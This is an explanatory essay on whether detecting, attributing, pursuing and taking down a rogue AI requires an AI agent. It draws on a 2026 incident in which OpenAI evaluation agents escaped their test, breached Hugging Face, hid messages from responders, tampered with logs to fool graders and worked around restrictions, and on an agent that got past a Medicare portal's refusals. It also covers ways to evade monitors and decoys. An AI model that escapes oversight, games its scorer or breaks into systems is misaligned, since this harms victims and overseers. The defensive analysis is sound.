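# Which stages of stopping a rogue AI need an AI agent: detection, attribution, pursuit and takedown

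## What would make a defender an agent rather than a tool?

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of its developers and users, in ways they did not intend. This definition requires neither malice nor a minimum level of harm, so it is wider than some others. Yoshua Bengio's essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) describes autonomous entities that set and pursue their own goals, possibly as steps towards goals that people gave them. Bengio reserves the phrase "potentially rogue AI" for autonomous systems whose behaviour could be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. Journalists use the word more loosely. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers, and the broadcaster DW ran the story as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), though the damage fell far short of catastrophe. The wider sense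 is more useful for thinking about defence, because a defender usually has to respond before it can tell how bad things might get.

Interdiction means actively finding, following and stopping a rogue AI. Hardening makes the likely targets more difficult to harm, and containment at the source keeps an AI from leaving its developer's control. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that hardening would also work against an AI that perfectly obeys an owner who is the attacker. The established practice closest to interdiction is taking down a botnet, a network of compromised computers that someone controls remotely without their owners' consent.

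Stopping a rogue AI involves four stages. Detection means noticing that something hostile or uncontrolled is happening. Attribution means establishing which system is acting, where it came from, and whether anyone directs it. Pursuit means tracking the target's copies, accounts and machines as they change. Takedown means removing those copies and the target's means of acting or returning.

### The Hugging Face incident

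In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents running on two of the models, chiefly an internal research model, escaped the isolated test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), led by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission and about 700 that joined the attack. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced on 16 July that it had contained the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their own research network. According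 to OpenAI's technical report, the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left with an outside service, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that its investigators had been following the same traces. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

Most of the public record comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and an inquiry by METR. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* stresses that OpenAI dictated the inquiry's scope. METR says that its three researchers had six days on the premises and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, so the counts are estimates. The accounts differ somewhat on motive. Hugging Face's forensic timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, treats the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, while METR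 thinks the agents were mainly after clues to how the automated scorer worked. Either way, the agents were cheating on a test, and neither account says a person ordered the attack.

The case also shows that the four stages need not come in order. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes removing the attacker's foothold and rebuilding the affected machines while the company still did not know which model had attacked it. The company considered both a commercial model with its safeguards defeated and an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. So takedown, at least on Hugging Face's own machines, came before attribution. For several days the company could not have known that the attacker was a rogue AI, because that depends on whether a person is directing the system, which only attribution can settle.

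At OpenAI, responders had to go through the stages more than once. A monitoring alert on 27 June led them to the evaluation, and the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After a second alert, on 5 July, responders took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and they added further restrictions over that day and the next. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. An internal team had noticed an earlier board in late May, but its significance had not reached the people who led the July response. Such a clean-up closes the routes that responders have found, but the models keep running and will look for others. The takedown failed because the responders had not seen what they were dealing with, and the remedy was to start again from detection.

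### Three capacities

Whether a defender needs an AI agent for any of these stages depends on what counts as an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, states that no definition is widely accepted and does not propose a new one. Three capacities matter most for judging whether a defence is an agent.

Persistence means keeping a goal, and a memory of progress towards it, over time and through setbacks. An IT department's ticket queue has a simple form of this, since it keeps each open problem and its history until someone closes it, but it doesn't plan or repair anything. Open-ended planning means choosing and revising steps that nobody listed in advance. A route planner does this within narrow limits. It works out a route that no programmer wrote down and changes it when a road closes, but the driver chooses the destination and does the driving. Autonomous action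 means changing things in the world without a person approving each step. A script that deletes old files every night acts autonomously, but it doesn't plan or remember previous runs.

A thermostat has only some of the properties of an agent. It holds a set temperature through the night and switches the boiler on without a person's instruction, so it acts autonomously and has limited persistence. But it doesn't plan, and few people would call it an agent.

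An AI agent is an AI system that combines all three capacities to a substantial degree. A bounded tool does a specified task within fixed limits and leaves goals and consequential choices to people. Automation acts without case-by-case approval, under rules set beforehand, and need not involve open-ended planning. The file-deleting script and a firewall rule that blocks an address after ten failed logins are both examples of automation.

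The systems that attacked Hugging Face pass this test easily. The company found that most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed and led nowhere, but new attempts quickly replaced the failed ones and together opened a way through (Fortune, 2026). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that before the incident OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Some agents looked for credentials while others coordinated, and no person approved the steps. But much of the persistence lay outside any single agent. The message board let agents take up work where others had left off, as a case file does for a team of analysts, so the project could outlast the runs that had started it.

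*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is acting as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon. In the paper's example, a user writing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system is given only the topic and goes through the literature unaided, so the user no longer chooses which papers matter.

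Directness of impact corresponds closely to autonomous action, and underspecification and long-term planning together come close to open-ended planning. Persistence has no exact counterpart on their list. A system can be goal-directed for a fraction of a second, as a program choosing a single chess move is, and retain nothing afterwards. Persistence is most of the difficulty in chasing a target that disappears for three days and comes back under another name, which is a reason to count it separately.

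Chan and colleagues describe many factory robots as autonomous but not as agents. These robots run for long periods with no operator, but they work strictly inside the factory and affect only the product in front of them. Much defensive software is similar. A program that disconnects any machine showing a known infection is automation, even if it acts a thousand times a night without approval.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but unable to move, has none, however intelligent they are. Affordances are separate from autonomous action, which means acting without a person's approval. A system with access to an entire network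 has wide affordances, but it has no autonomous action if a person must approve each use of that access. A nightly script can do only one narrow thing, but it does so without asking anyone.

Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) has no such preference if its training only rewards accurate probabilities, but it acquires one if its designers artificially give one category twice the weight of another. By this definition, an intrusion alarm has a preference if its makers treat a missed attack as worse than a false alarm. Nearly every useful alarm is built on some decision like this, so a preference alone cannot separate agents from tools. Bengio and colleagues add a more demanding condition, which overlaps with the capacity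 of persistence, that a system needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal in order to pursue it.

Their third pillar, intelligence, covers knowledge, memory and reasoning, including planning. The three-capacity test requires less than this. A model could explain a million log entries better than any analyst and still be a bounded tool if it neither chooses the next step nor takes it. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar separation between intelligence and agency when they propose a "Scientist AI", which would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals.

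The three pillars and the three capacities also have different purposes. Bengio and colleagues use the pillars to explain what makes an AI dangerous. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. The capacities are for working out what a job requires. But if Bengio and colleagues are right, their argument also matters to a defender choosing between a tool and an agent, because a defender that can manage with a bounded tool avoids deploying a second dangerous system to deal with the first.

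### The defender and its parts

The defender is the whole defending side, including its people, institutions, software and any AI. Any serious defender has all three capacities even without software. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research institute. Participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such a committee has a goal, argues about plans and revises them, and the government it advises can act. Stopping a rogue AI does require goals and plans, but people and institutions can supply them, so the more useful question is whether any AI within the defender must also have them.

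Hugging Face's response in July combined language models and human work. Language models sorted the security alerts and flagged the compromise, and more language models went through the attacker's log to reconstruct what had happened. The company's teams worked around the clock, and it brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to the police. Hugging Face calls its log-reading programs "analysis agents", but whether they are agents under the three-capacity test depends on what they were free to choose and do. The label "tool" is also unreliable. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) uses "specialized tool AI" for a class of countermeasure that includes RAND's hunter/killer AI, a proposed AI that would spread through networks to find and remove a rogue AI.

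For each stage of interdiction, we need to establish whether it requires persistence, planning or autonomous action, and if so, whether people, ordinary software or an AI provides each one. Suppose a company discovers that an intruder has taken several hundred passwords. A ticket queue keeps the case open over the weekend. An analyst decides which accounts to close first and changes her plan when one turns out to be a decoy. A script then closes the accounts on her list without asking her to approve each one. The response involves persistence, planning and autonomous action, but no AI agent. This remains true if a language model drafts the list, provided the analyst actually decides which accounts to close first.

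A tool can become an agent without anyone replacing the model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even their non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers automatically, and feeding the results back in. Similarly, if the company's script executes the model's list directly, returns the outcome to the model and asks for the next list, the script and the model together form an AI agent. Whether the defender is an agent therefore depends on the whole loop, and mostly on whether a person in it has the time and knowledge to choose differently. A tired analyst who approves four hundred recommendations an hour doesn't have time to consider each one.

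Calling a component an agent does not make it answerable for anything. Chan and colleagues argue that people can be responsible for what their agents do, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They make this point in response to critics who fear that talk of AI agency lets companies escape responsibility. The organisation that sends an AI after a rogue system is still the defender, and it has to answer for any damage the AI causes in the pursuit.

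### A claim in two halves

One hypothesis is that interdiction requires the defender to use an AI agent and that no other defence does. Either claim could be true without the other. The first holds if at least one stage that the defender cannot skip requires an AI that combines persistence, open-ended planning and autonomous action, because no arrangement of people, ordinary software and bounded tools could do the work well enough and soon enough. It is not enough for agents to be convenient or cheaper. The second claim covers every other defence, such as repairing software flaws, isolating models during tests or screening their outputs, so a single good counterexample would disprove it.

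The first half is appealing because a target that replans within seconds of each failure seems to require a pursuer that replans too. Statements from both companies lean toward this view but don't go that far. Hugging Face concludes that defenders must use AI to keep pace, and OpenAI calls for safeguards that work at the speed of the agents themselves. Neither requires an agent, because defenders can use AI without using an AI agent, and plain automation is already very fast.

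The definition says an agent has the three capacities "to a substantial degree", and the hypothesis depends on where that threshold is set. If it is low enough for an automatic account-locking system to count as an agent, the claim that interdiction needs an agent is easy to defend, but the claim that other defences don't need one fails, because ordinary security software would be full of agents. If the threshold is very high, the second claim holds but the first fails, because people with good tools could do nearly everything without such an agent. The hypothesis is interesting only if there is a single threshold at which interdiction needs an agent and no other defence does.

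The Hugging Face case is only a partial test of this. If people and bounded tools managed a stage in July 2026, that stage does not always need an agent, but they might not manage it against a more difficult target. This target was easy in one respect, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Once the company understood what was happening, it could stop the evaluation and shut the models down. A defender could not shut down a rogue AI this way if it had copies on machines whose owners were unknown or unwilling to help.

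## Can a bounded tool detect a rogue AI?

A bounded tool can do most of detection, and companies have relied on such tools for decades to notice human intruders. Detection has four steps. First, software records what happens on a network, such as logins, commands and file transfers. Second, a program scores these events, either against fixed rules or with a model that estimates how unusual each one is. The third step is correlation, which means finding weak signals that are significant together. Finally, someone with the authority to act has to be told what was found.

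Suppose an account logs in at three in the morning and reads two hundred passwords, and the machine it is using then connects to a file-sharing site for the first time. Each event has many innocent explanations, but together they justify waking someone up. To connect them, a program needs a store of recent events and a rule for matching accounts to machines, but it doesn't need to plan or change anything.

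Detection software can run day and night without being persistent. A simple login monitor counts an account's failed attempts over ten minutes, then discards the count and starts again. If an intruder returns after a month, the monitor can't connect the two visits, but an analyst who has kept the case open can.

Even fixed rules would probably have caught parts of the attack on Hugging Face. The security software company Elastic used public accounts of the attack to match its existing rules to each stage. One rule looks for a data-processing program that suddenly opens a command line, and another for rapid requests for many stored secrets. Elastic recommends watching for outcomes like these. An AI can easily vary its methods, but it still has to get hold of credentials and use them. Elastic made this comparison after the attack, has a product to sell, and doesn't claim complete coverage.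 Rules that judge internet addresses by their reputation would have done worse. The agents sent their commands through public file-drop sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out that those addresses have excellent reputations.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Rogue AI activity is so rare compared with ordinary activity that even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a network handles 10 million sessions a day, and a rogue AI is running 10 of them. A test that catches 99% of the rogue sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 800 hours of work a day.

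If a second test of the same quality makes mistakes independently of the first, it confirms nearly all the true alarms and repeats only 0.1% of the false ones, which leaves about 10 of each. An analyst could check those 20 alarms in under two hours. The same result follows from the odds that a session is rogue, which each alarm multiplies by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate (0.99/0.001, or 990). The odds start at about one to a million, rise to about one to a thousand after one alarm, and are roughly even after a second.

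Two tests are independent if an innocent session that sets off one is no more likely than any other innocent session to set off the other. Real signals are seldom independent, because one innocent cause often sets off several alarms. An engineer who moves a database overnight logs in at an odd hour, reads many credentials and transfers large files. If one in five of the first test's false alarms also sets off the second test, 2,000 false alarms a day remain instead of 10. Tests can also share blind spots. If both rely on records from the same machine, an intruder who controls that machine can defeat both.

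OpenAI's research network had an extreme version of this problem. Staff were deliberately running agents that attack software, so scans, break-in attempts and strange logins could all be explained by that work.

An attack is rarely a single event, which helps the defender. The agents at Hugging Face left thousands of records, some of them odd in ways that a human intruder's would not be. Elastic lists commands that the agents repeated seconds after they had succeeded, skilled break-ins followed by malformed commands, and searches that contained the name of the test they were trying to pass. It advises using these oddities as supporting evidence, not as grounds for automatic blocking. A defender who scores an account's behaviour over several days has many more chances to notice the attack than one who scores each session separately.

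### Hugging Face's alert triage

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face says it discovered the intrusion by correlating signals that its language models had picked out of the daily noise. However, according to noze's summary of the longer technical timeline that the company published on 27 July, several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack, but the company's systems and staff didn't combine them at the time or raise their severity as they should have. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes the agents' early probing as a series of low-confidence signals, each below the threshold for escalation.

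These accounts are compatible if the correlation worked, but late. The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face machine early on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

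The language models that surfaced the intrusion did a bounded job. They read records and marked the ones that mattered, and people decided what to do. The obvious way to catch the attack earlier would have been to lower the threshold for escalation, which would have produced more false alarms. Language models make the extra alarms more manageable because they can give each of 10,000 alarms a first reading, which no team of analysts would have time to do. But a model that reads the same alert as the original detector, with no further evidence, is not an independent second test, because it will often be wrong about the same sessions.

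Elastic sells a similar system, which uses language models to combine scattered alerts into a single account of an attack. The company replayed the Hugging Face intrusion through it, using published details and mock data. The replay shows how the product works, but it is weak evidence that it would have found the attack in a real network's traffic, before anybody knew what to look for.

### OpenAI's three alerts

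A port sweep, in which a program tries one connection point after another to see which will respond, set off the alert of 27 June. The evening before, agents had gained administrator rights over an internal server that stored software packages. Responders traced the sweep to the hacking evaluation. According to OpenAI, they also established that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. So within a day or so of the takeover, the responders knew much of what had happened, though apparently not about the administrator accounts. The on-call staff nevertheless advised letting the run continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but some hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability.

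The alert of 5 July was partly luck. The agents had sent so much traffic through the package server that it stopped working late on 4 July, and staff restoring it noticed unusual activity. This time the responders found accounts and plug-ins that the agents had installed, and concluded that the agents had administrator control. They rebuilt the server, but the leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board that the June responders had identified.

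On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions on the package servers. Responders linked the requests to the hacking evaluation and began stopping it the same day. They had no reason yet to connect the alert with Hugging Face, which had announced its breach three days earlier. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

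The June alert is good evidence that the tools worked and people failed to act, because the responders had found the message board and let the run continue. But that explanation doesn't fit the breach itself. OpenAI's account mentions no alert between 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, and 19 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate and that it learned of the breach a week late.

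OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The company says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight. If it is roughly right, a bounded tool could have provided the warning that was missing in July, since the monitor only reads and flags text.

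A competing interpretation is that nobody connected the alerts, and that a system with lasting memory would have. An internal team had seen a message board in late May, the June responders found one again, and the July responders found that agents had taken over the server that hosted it. Anyone who knew about all three findings might have concluded that the models would keep finding ways to communicate, whichever routes OpenAI closed.

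Lasting memory would have helped, but a shared case file could have supplied it without an AI agent, with a rule that a third incident on the same server goes to a senior manager. A language model could search old cases for any that resemble a new alert. Still, failed escalation explains more of what went wrong than the lack of memory does. In June, the responders already knew about the message board and judged that the run could go on, so memory might not have changed their decision.

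OpenAI's remedy mostly reverses the burden of proof. The company now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, responders needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds. Such rules are practical only if serious alerts are fairly rare, because a company that paused its research for each of 10,000 false alarms a day would soon abandon the rule.

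### The Medicare portal

Another incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance programme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server, but did not access individual patient records. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent first gained access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

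Only part of that delay was a failure of detection. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. So it took up to 55 days for anyone to notice the break-in, and about four more weeks for OpenAI to tell the victim. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which agency staff checked once a day, and they saw it almost 36 hours later. Better software would not have shortened the delay after detection by much. OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the matter in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

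The Australian side missed the break-in. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent before it found a way round, and that the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach. An ordinary rule can detect a string of refusals followed by a success, provided that the server records the refusals and somebody has written the rule. The portal held statistics, not medical records, so it may not have seemed worth close attention. But a rogue AI doesn't necessarily choose targets that a defender considers valuable, and this agent was looking for an answer about skin medicines.

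### Threat hunting

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of earlier training and evaluation for signs that its agents might have affected other organisations. It found the Australian break-in this way, rather than by following up an alert from Australia. This is close to what security specialists call threat hunting. An analyst assumes that the existing alarms have missed something, forms a hypothesis about what an intruder might be doing, works out what traces that would leave, and looks for them. She then uses what she finds to form the next hypothesis.

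A hunter might have found the agents' second message board, but a fixed rule would have missed it. The agents had first left each other notes in text files. After OpenAI rebuilt the package server, the agents wrote their messages into folder names instead. A rule that searched files for suspicious text would have found nothing. A hunter might ask where else the agents could leave notes, list every place they could write to, and find thousands of folders with strange names. She would then want to know which agents were reading them and what those agents did next.

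Nobody could write out the steps of a threat hunt in advance, and the hunt might last for weeks. Threat hunting therefore requires open-ended planning and persistence, which makes it the strongest case for an AI agent in detection.

But people already hunt this way, and they can leave the tedious parts to software. According to Information Age, OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. No team could read more than a tiny fraction of them, so software must have done most of the searching. The company still had to decide to check whether its agents had done the same thing to anyone else.

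Even an AI that chose its own hypotheses would not need all three capacities of an agent, because hunting is mostly reading. With read-only access to copies of the records, it could pursue one line of enquiry after another for months without changing anything outside its own notes. Deciding what to investigate would make it more than a bounded tool, but without autonomous action it would not be an AI agent.

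Besides reading data, hunters disconnect machines to examine them, install new sensors, and ask other companies for access. A person can approve each of these steps, and an investigation that takes weeks can usually wait an hour for permission. The argument for giving the program more freedom becomes serious when too few skilled people are available to judge its requests, or when the target moves on before they answer.

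### Decoys

A defender can do some of the hunter's thinking in advance by planting decoys. These include honeypots, which are fake systems with no legitimate use, as well as fake passwords and access keys. Employees have no reason to touch them, so almost any contact is suspicious. In the illustration with 10 million daily sessions, suppose decoys attract only 3 of the 10 rogue sessions and one in 10 million innocent sessions. The defender then gets three true alarms and one false alarm a day. The decoys miss most of the rogue sessions, but an analyst can take every alarm seriously.

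SANS recommends using fake identities, credentials, package stores and whole clusters of machines as decoys. It argues that AI agents cannot easily tell decoys from real systems, and that decoys both slow an attacker down and expose it. It gives no test results for these claims, and the writer, Rob T. Lee, co-wrote the post-mortem whose advice he is passing on.

The Hugging Face incident offers some indirect evidence that decoy credentials could detect a rogue AI. On 10 July an agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked, and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. On 19 July agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems. If a defender had planted a fake credential in either place, an agent would probably have tried it, and the attempt would have been enough to raise an alarm. OpenAI now plans to add "deception-based tripwires".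 However, these agents were collecting every credential they could find and had little reason to suspect a trap, so the incident doesn't show how well decoys would work on an AI that was looking out for them.

Decoys are a bounded but partial substitute for hunting. They catch only a target that explores, and only where somebody has placed them. A fake credentials file on the Medicare server might well have caught the agent there, since it was reading internal files. But someone at Services Australia would have had to decide beforehand that a portal full of public statistics needed one. Decoys still require planning, which people have to do before the attack and repeat as their systems change.

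### When the target knows it is watched

The 99% hit rate in the illustration assumes the target isn't trying to avoid the test. Suppose the rogue AI learns which behaviour sets off the alarm and avoids it in eight sessions out of ten. The test now produces two true alarms a day and still 10,000 false ones. A second test helps less than before, because a target that knows about both can avoid both.

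The agents in July mostly tried to fool the automated scorer, rather than anyone looking for a rogue AI. METR and Redwood Research, its partner in the inquiry, told Forlini that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately. This included a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions, and one lead agent often assigned the concealment work to others. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors saw. It also found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, and says they were highly explicit about their deceptions in their chain of thought.

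OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have caught the attack early is based on agents that wrote their plans down freely. A model that expected a monitor to read its reasoning might leave incriminating plans out, giving the same monitor much less evidence.

A target can also attack the monitoring itself. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but an intruder with control of a sensor could switch it off or feed it false records. Ordinary automation can limit this by copying every record to a separate system that the target cannot alter, and by raising an alarm when a sensor unexpectedly goes silent.

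Decoys work less well once the target knows about them. If one agent had recognised a fake credential, it could have warned hundreds of others through the message board. But an AI that suspects any credential might be a trap has to spend time checking them or leave some real ones unused, so even a decoy that catches nothing may slow it down.

People have to keep revising the rules, decoys and hypotheses if the target learns. In July, the agents got round OpenAI's new restrictions in about a day, and the company didn't notice for eleven days. If human hunters can't keep up with such changes, the case for an AI that forms its own hypotheses becomes much stronger, though read-only access might still be enough for it.

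## Does attribution need an agent, or access to evidence?

Attributing an attack by an AI means answering four questions: which model acted, whose computers it ran on, who is responsible for it, and whether anyone directed it. Answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others. Similarly, a getaway car's number plate identifies the car and usually its owner, but the driver may have stolen the car and may be working for someone else.

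OpenAI now attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. That model is similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. One agent running on Sol executed code on a Hugging Face machine, for example, and another copied rows from a private dataset. On 19 July, agents running on a third model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Even an investigator inside OpenAI who recognised those keys and code could easily have blamed the wrong model.

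Finding out whose computers the agents ran on was harder from the outside. They ran on OpenAI's research machines, but they attacked through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without requiring a login. They controlled the captured machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face, which those machines checked for new commands every five seconds. They also used real Hugging Face users' credentials. So the most obvious traces led to a cloud customer, some ordinary users and Hugging Face itself.

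Responsibility is partly a matter of law and ethics, so even a complete record of events may not settle who is responsible. OpenAI ran the test and switched off safeguards, but the agents exploited both unknown flaws in another company's package server and an application that somebody had left unprotected. People have to judge how much blame each party deserves.

An AI attacker is rogue only if nobody directed the attack. OpenAI's staff gave the agents their test tasks but didn't tell them to attack Hugging Face. Establishing this required seeing the agents' instructions, which were in OpenAI's records. A victim's logs record what an intruder did, but the same commands could come from agents trying to score well on a test or from agents working for a thief.

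### Clues from human organisations

Investigators faced similar problems long before AI agents could carry out intrusions. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, technical specialists work out how the intruder got in. At the operational level, analysts combine these findings with other information to form competing hypotheses about the attack and the kind of attacker. At the strategic level, leaders and senior analysts decide who was responsible, why they attacked, and what response is appropriate. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because investigators may be able to tell from a log exactly which flaw an intruder used but not the motive.

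Rid and Buchanan conclude that no purely technical routine can "fully automate attribution". They wrote this long before language models could analyse an attack, so it is weak evidence about what software can do today. But part of their argument doesn't depend on technology. Governments decide when attribution is good enough to act on, and they spend more effort on it when the damage is greater. A language model could draft hypotheses and look for holes in them, but a government would still have to decide how sure it needs to be before accusing another country.

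They also stress what intelligence officers call aperture, the range of sources that an investigation can draw on. Their main example is MOONLIGHT MAZE, a series of intrusions into American military and research networks that came to light in 1998. The digital evidence at first overwhelmed the FBI's investigators. Military intelligence staff then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead photographs, which they checked for new communications equipment at suspected buildings. These extra sources let investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which more analysis of the same logs probably would not have done.

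Many of the usual clues to an attacker's identity come from how people organise their work, and these become unreliable if the attacker is an AI with no sponsor. In one case that Rid and Buchanan describe, American prosecutors noted that a group of Chinese military hackers had set their control system to stop checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time, a schedule that an AI agent wouldn't need to keep. Rid and Buchanan also suggest that an intruder who keeps attacking a target it has already broken into may belong to a large organisation with confused lines of command. The agents at Hugging Face also repeated commands that had already succeeded, so an analyst following this rule might have suspected a large organisation.

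Other attribution methods still work. Rid and Buchanan mention a spying operation whose code contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which helped indicate what its operators wanted. The July agents searched for the name of the test they were taking. A thief would have little use for the test's solutions, so an attentive investigator could have suspected that an AI company's test was the source. But several companies might run the same test, and a spy might want to copy the research behind it.

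An attacker might also have a hidden sponsor. *Honing Cyber Attribution* discusses states that disguise their role in attacks by delegating them to non-state groups. A government could use an AI in the same way and later claim that the AI had escaped. Investigators who suspect a rogue AI therefore need evidence that nobody ordered the attack, beyond the lack of an obvious sponsor.

### Reading the attacker's log

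Hugging Face had a lot of technical evidence but very little from other sources. Its "analysis agents", which were language models, read the attacker's full log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, extracted traces that could help identify the intruder, listed the credentials it had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

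Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models that run on their providers' servers, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. It advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an attack, though it says it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

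A program that only reads a fixed log is not an AI agent, even if it persists and plans, because it changes nothing outside its own notes. The same is true of a threat hunter with read-only access. Hugging Face doesn't say how much freedom its programs had, and the results it lists required only reading and writing.

Suppose the program finds a password in the log that may still work. If it tries the password, it is acting on somebody's account. It could instead list the password for an employee to ask the account's owner about. This is slower, but the log won't change in the meantime. The employee can also check each of the program's claims against the original entries.

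Another reason to limit a log reader's powers is that an attacker could leave text in a log to mislead a language model that reads it. Some of the July agents did something similar when they printed text designed to mislead the automated graders of their tests. A misled model that can only write reports will produce a bad report, which a person may catch, but if the model can also close accounts or contact other companies, the attacker may be able to make it do so.

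Despite this analysis, Hugging Face still didn't know on 16 July which model had attacked it. A faster or more independent reader of the log would probably have had the same difficulty. Models write in characteristic ways, so comparing the attacker's commands with samples from known models might have narrowed the list. But the main attacker was an internal research model that only a few OpenAI staff used, so outsiders had no samples of it.

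### How the two companies found the match

OpenAI was investigating the same case from the other side without knowing it. Its investigators followed up the alerts of 19 July and found that agents in an earlier test run had used a file on an outside storage platform to attack the package server. The file led the security team to a single account, where the agents had stored stolen credentials and attack code between 9 and 13 July. The account belonged to an innocent user whose login details had already leaked.

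On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that storage account and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and that its investigation had turned up both the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI discovered it was the source of the break-in by making this request.

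Before that exchange, neither company had attributed the attack from its own evidence. Hugging Face had a hostname and an account but couldn't see what was running behind them. OpenAI held stolen credentials but didn't know they came from the break-in it had read about. Its records also contained the agents' side of the attack, and a long enough search would presumably have found it, but until 20 July nobody at OpenAI had a reason to search them for the attack on Hugging Face.

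The matches varied in strength. Anyone who had found the leaked login details could have used the storage account, so a match on the account alone would have been inconclusive. The matching credentials were better evidence, though OpenAI says only that they made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The matching hostname made a coincidence much less plausible. OpenAI's staff had decided which files to examine and whom to ask. The final step was comparing two lists, which required no long-range planning or action inside another company's systems.

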